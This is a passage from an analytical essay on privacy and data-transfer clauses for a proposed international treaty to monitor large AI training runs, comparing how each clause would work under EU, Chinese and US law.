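A fixed list of data fields helps in Europe, China and the United States. European judges have rejected headings that end in "etc.", Chinese regulators could classify each field beforehand, and American providers would know what the treaty exemption covered. The U.S. Code similarly limits chemical weapons reporting to the "minimum amount of information and data necessary".

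The existing AI proposals take the opposite approach. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, a report on a monitored run "must include, but is not limited to" all the training code and data, and the technical body may ask for any further documents. Inspectors could reasonably want that freedom, because a determined cheat will look for whatever the form leaves out. But providers could not tell in advance what they would have to export, and training data can contain personal information about millions of people who have never dealt with the customer. The agency should request such material separately for a particular run and read it on site.

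Closed lists also go out of date. An amendment to the Second Protocol takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single government could keep an obsolete field in place. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for technical changes to its annexes, under which a change counts as approved if the executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. The two-thirds vote in Clause 7 is faster still for company fields, though China might have to export a field it had voted against. It would probably ask for a right to opt out, and any opt-out should be public.

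> Clause 8. The Agency shall use personal data only to detect training runs that this Agreement prohibits. It shall delete a person's data within 12 months of the end of the run, unless the Supervisor finds objective evidence connecting that person with a prohibited run. It shall keep no personal data for more than five years.

Article 14 of the Second Protocol limits the use of data to the protocol's purposes and requires governments to keep data no longer than necessary. Each country's law sets either exact retention periods or a system of regular reviews. The agency has no national law to set these periods, so its treaty needs to specify them.

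The 12-month retention period is a compromise. If the agency deleted owners' codes after three months, a developer could train one part of a model in January and another in July, and the agency could not match the two reports. A European court might still find 12 months too long for people who are not suspected of anything. The agency would have to show that comparing new reports with older ones was part of the check.

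### Who may see the data

> Clause 9. The Agency shall not disclose personal data to a Party, the Executive Council or anyone else without prior authorisation from the Party that supplied them. If it finds a prohibited run, it shall tell all Parties the company, the country and the size of the run.

The rule on prior authorisation comes from the Second Protocol, which applies it whenever a government wants to pass data to another country or an international organisation. Intelligence services use a similar principle, often called originator control, when they share secrets with allies.

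The two drafts linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute differ on who sees information about declared runs. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, the agency keeps this information to itself unless it finds a violation, and then gives all members enough to judge the case. In the later agreement by Scher and colleagues, the technical body shares the information with the United States and China so that each can verify compliance independently. That change may have made the plan more attractive to the two governments, but Germany would find it much harder to send personal data.

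A member government's own law may require it to share the data it receives. Under the US chemical weapons act, for example, federal officials must give confidential business information to other federal agencies to enforce that act "or any other law", and to congressional committees that request it in writing. If an AI act copied those rules, an engineer's details could reach tax or immigration officials. Clause 9 would prevent this only if the agency withheld the details from the US government or Congress wrote a narrower law.

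The clause gives the supplying government a veto, which it could abuse to protect a favoured company. The duty to name companies that break the rules limits this abuse. That duty would not help if the violator were an individual, because disclosing her identity would still need her government's consent. In an emergency, such as a banned run already under way, the treaty could allow an independent reviewer to approve disclosure, but only to the officials who could stop it.

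> Clause 10. Only staff designated by the Director-General may read personal data. They shall not be government employees or take instructions from any government. Two of them, of different nationalities, must act together to reveal a name. The Agency shall log every access, and staff shall not remove any copy from an inspected site.

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments. Scher and colleagues' draft adds practical controls, including supervised, logged access to training data and a ban on inspectors removing data or storage devices. Excluding officials on loan would also remove the staff most likely to be covered persons under the US bulk data rule.

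Governments can pressure their citizens even if they don't employ them. A Chinese analyst with family in Beijing might find it hard to refuse a request from the security services, and an American who hoped to return to a government job would also have reason to cooperate. Requiring two nationalities makes a secret leak harder but does not prevent one.

The chemical weapons act applies its secrecy rules to both American officials and the treaty body's employees, and either can face up to five years in prison for a wilful leak. Immunity could block the prosecution of an employee unless the organisation waived it, so the AI treaty should require the Director-General to waive it for serious leaks. States will also want a say in who inspects them. The If Anyone Builds It draft would let both the inspected country and the country requesting the inspection approve the team, but access must begin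 within 24 hours, so they would have to agree on a list of inspectors beforehand.

### Oversight and a remedy despite immunity

> Clause 11. An independent Supervisor of five members shall investigate the Agency's handling of personal data. It may see any file and order the Agency to correct, delete or stop using data. Its orders bind the Agency. Members serve a single six-year term and take no instructions.

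European law requires independent supervision, which under the Second Protocol includes powers to investigate, act on complaints and order corrections. The Protocol assigns these powers to national regulators, but an agency with immunity has to create its own supervisor, as the European Patent Organisation did.

Interpol is a closer parallel in one respect, because China, Russia and the United States all belong to it. People can ask its Commission for the Control of Files whether Interpol holds data on them, and can request correction or deletion. The Commission's decisions bind Interpol. Critics say that cases take too long and that governments still use Interpol's notices against political opponents. The AI agency's supervisor would need its own staff and a protected budget, because a council that disliked its rulings could otherwise cut its funding.

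> Clause 12. Anyone may complain to the Supervisor about the use of her data and take the Supervisor's decision to binding arbitration at the Agency's expense. If the Agency harms her, she may also claim compensation in the courts of the Party that supplied the data. That Party shall not plead its own immunity or the Agency's.

In *Waite and Kennedy* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights let Germany grant immunity to the European Space Agency, partly because the workers who wanted to sue it had reasonable alternative ways to protect their rights. Arbitration would be the alternative here, and compensation from a government would cover the risk that the agency might not pay.

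The US chemical weapons act already makes a government liable for the actions of an international body's staff. If an inspector takes or reveals a company's secrets without authorisation, the company can claim compensation from the United States in the Court of Federal Claims. Once the company has established an initial case, the government must disprove it. Other federal courts hear claims for wrongful acts by inspectors, and the government cannot plead sovereign immunity in either kind of case. A company making a claim about its secrets must give a year's notice, during which officials seek redress through diplomacy.

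Congress designed this mainly for trade secrets, so it would need changes to suit an engineer whose login times had leaked. She might have no financial loss to show, and compensation would not correct a false record, so she would also need the supervisor. She could not easily complain about a release she did not know about, so the agency would need to notify her of any release of her name once doing so would no longer endanger an investigation.

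Some of the American act's penalties would be unwelcome in an AI treaty. If the United States loses a claim because of a foreign member of the inspectorate, the act freezes that person's assets and imposes other sanctions for at least ten years, though the sanctions may end early if someone compensates the government in full. Foreign staff whose wilful leaks cause such losses are also barred from the country, along with their spouses and minor children. These penalties might deter leaks, but they could also deter good people from working for the agency.

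### The national-security exception

Governments will demand a right to withhold information for national security, and most comparable instruments give them one. Under the Second Protocol's procedure for orders sent between governments, a state can refuse on grounds taken from the Budapest Convention, which include harm to its security or other essential interests. Article 14 therefore restricts refusals based on privacy but still allows those based on security. Under the main world trade agreement on goods, no member has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives EU members a similar right, so Germany would want the exception too.

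Such a clause could defeat the treaty even if governments rarely used it. If they withheld four of the 400 reports each year, the agency would receive 99 per cent, but the missing four might describe the only banned runs. Those four would probably come from military laboratories or companies close to the state, whose work other governments most want to check. A government could also easily give a plausible reason for withholding a report, since a report on a defence contractor could reveal military plans.

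International courts offer only modest help when a state refuses to share information. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), Djibouti had asked for a French judge's file on the death of a magistrate, and France refused because the file contained intelligence material. Their treaty let a state refuse if it considered that sharing would harm its essential interests. The International Court of Justice held that France had to act in good faith and accepted that its grounds fell within the exception. The court found France in breach only because France had not given Djibouti its reasons.

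Even that much review may not be available. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the UN cybercrime convention, and all three have opted out of the clause that sends disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. The United States and China would very likely insist on the same right to opt out in an AI treaty, so the exception has to work without review by a court or arbitrator.

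> Clause 13. A Party may withhold a field if disclosing it would seriously endanger national security, but it may not withhold the run's country, quarter or size band. Within five days, a minister shall give the Agency written reasons. Within 30 days, the Party shall offer another way to show that the run complies. Until it does so, the Agency shall report the run to all Parties as unverified.

The duty to offer another way comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. During a challenge inspection, a country can cover sensitive equipment and switch off computer displays, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns by other means. If the concern is about a training run, the country might let inspectors count the chips or let experts from a neutral country read the full report on site.

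Suppose a military site has 1,000 H100s, which can perform about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations in a quarter at half capacity. The government withholds the customers' names but reports three runs, each between 5 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations. If all three were at the bottom of that range, 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations would be unaccounted for, enough for two banned runs. The agency would know it needed an exact total or a closer look at the site. Under a blanket exception, it might not know that the three runs had happened.

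Some governments might still consider the three protected fields too revealing. A military planner could argue that even the date and size of a run show when a new weapon system will be ready, and China could treat the amount of computing used at a very large site as important data. Governments might accept broader bands or a six-month delay for declared military sites. Either change would make the agency's checks slower and less precise but would preserve some record of each run.

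Domestic law could also reopen a gap that the treaty had closed. The U.S. Code's *National security exception* (2019) lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection of any American facility if he decides it "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains no such general power, and arms-control specialists criticised Congress for inviting other members to copy the exception. The founders should expect Congress to include a similar exception in an AI act. They could make Clause 13 the only permitted ground for refusal, and let other members withhold comparable reports after a refusal that breached it. That might discourage abuse, but it could also lead every major power to report less.

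Clause 13 is also limited to runs that a government admits to having. A government that wanted to hide a run would not invoke it, so the agency would have to find such runs through chip counts, whistleblowers and intelligence from members.

The narrow exception still seems better than no exception or a blanket one. The United States and China would probably refuse to sign a treaty without an exception, and a blanket one would make the most important reports optional. Under the narrow exception, if one country declared 30 runs unverified in a year and its rival declared two, everyone could see the difference and decide how to respond.

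### What must follow signature

After signing a treaty, the EU must "conclude" it, the equivalent of ratification. The Council takes that decision, and the European Parliament would almost certainly have to consent to such a treaty. The EU signed the UN cybercrime convention in October 2025, but the Dutch register showed no EU ratification in mid-2026. EU Monitor's *Toelichting bij COM(2025)417* (2025) summarises the Commission's separate proposal for concluding that convention. If the AI treaty were open only to states, the EU could instead authorise its members to join, as it did with the Second Protocol. Either way, Germany would need a law approving the treaty as well as the reporting statute.

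Requesting an opinion from the CJEU would cause a long delay. The opinion on the Canadian passenger agreement took about two and a half years, and it came after signature, so the parties had to negotiate again. The founders would do better to request an opinion when the text is mostly settled but before anyone signs. An adverse opinion would still be embarrassing, but the negotiators could fix the privacy clauses without asking other countries to ratify the treaty again.

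In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties that conflict with the country's laws, under a 1990 statute on treaty-making. An AI treaty would probably need this ratification because of Clause 4. The cyberspace regulator and the industry ministry would then have to name the authority that approves the reports, adapt the export assessment and decide which fields count as important data. Otherwise, local officials would have no instructions to treat the agency's reports differently from other exports.

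China could also ratify without changing its domestic rules. Vietnam did something like this with the UN cybercrime convention. It declared the convention "non-self-executing", meaning that the text is not domestic law by itself, and said it would implement the convention in line with Vietnamese law. If China made a similar declaration about Clauses 3 and 4, the Beijing provider would still be bound by the same domestic rules. The Second Protocol lists the reservations that parties may make and forbids all others, and the AI treaty should do the same. It should also forbid declarations that have the effect of a reservation, because governments sometimes call a reservation a declaration.

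The United States has a similar problem. José Medellín, a Mexican on death row in Texas, argued that the police had violated a treaty by not telling him he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his conviction and those of about 50 other Mexicans. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this ruling was not enforceable in American courts. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, which the justices read as a promise of future government action rather than an instruction to judges. They also held that President George W. Bush could not make the ruling binding by ordering state courts to follow it, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

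The clauses above use "shall" and avoid "undertakes" partly for this reason, but relying on wording alone would not be safe. The Senate can declare a treaty non-self-executing when it consents to ratification, and only Congress can create the criminal penalties that a reporting system would need. Medellín matters for the duties on providers and for the Stored Communications Act, because a court might not let a treaty change either without implementing legislation. It does not affect the exemption in the bulk data rule, which depends on the United States being a party to the agreement.

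Congress could model an AI act on the chemical weapons act, which exempts confidential business information from public-records requests but requires its disclosure to the treaty body. Officials who want to publish a company's information in the national interest must normally give 30 days' notice and hear any objection. The AI act would need similar provisions for reports, plus a clear rule letting cloud companies give customer records to the Commerce Department.

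Implementing laws can also narrow what a treaty requires. Congress exempted American companies from reporting and routine inspections for mixtures containing less than 10 per cent of certain chemicals, or less than 80 per cent of certain others. It also barred inspectors' samples from leaving the country for analysis. In an AI act, Congress could raise the reporting threshold from 10²² to 10²³ operations or require all names to stay in the United States. Other members would have a better chance of preventing this if they could read the American bill before they ratified, and Annex B would give them a reason to ask for it.

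The table shows what each clause would do in the three legal systems once the necessary domestic laws were in place.

| Clause | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Duty to report | States a public-interest purpose; a statute normally supplies the legal basis | Supports export without the usual procedures if a Chinese statute repeats the duty | Binds providers through an act of Congress |
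| 2. National authorities | Allows a transfer between public bodies | Keeps the provider from giving data to a foreign body | Exempts forwarding from the bulk data rule; filing needs a change to the Stored Communications Act |
| 3. Changes to domestic law | Provides the German or EU reporting law | Provides a special procedure for important data | Provides the change to the Stored Communications Act |
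| 4. Approved recipient | Works only if the safeguards meet EU standards | Gives standing approval; its effect on important data is uncertain | Adds little to Clause 5 |
| 5. Required and authorised transfers | Adds little to Clause 1 | Supports the standing approval | Meets the bulk data rule's exemption while the country remains a member |
| 6. Which law prevails | Cannot override the Charter of Fundamental Rights | Has an uncertain rank against Chinese statutes | Gives way to the Constitution and later acts of Congress |
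| 7. Closed list of fields | Meets the demand for precise rules | Lets regulators classify the fields in advance | Keeps reports within the treaty exemption |
| 8. Purpose and retention | Essential; 12 months may be too long | Helps with the security assessment | Not required for the exemption |
| 9. Onward transfer and member access | Essential, especially for disclosures to China and the United States | Limits American access to personal data | Limits Chinese and Russian access to personal data |
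| 10. Staff access | Reduces the risk of informal disclosure to governments | Reduces concern about American officials | Reduces contact with covered persons; export controls still apply to technical details |
| 11. Independent oversight | Essential | Helps show that the agency protects data | Not required for the exemption |
| 12. Individual remedy | Essential; arbitration can replace a court | Requires China to accept claims in its own courts | Requires Congress to waive immunity |
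| 13. National-security exception | Must be reconciled with members' rights under Article 346 | Probably a condition of joining; officials may seek a broader one | Probably a condition of joining; Congress may add a broader one |
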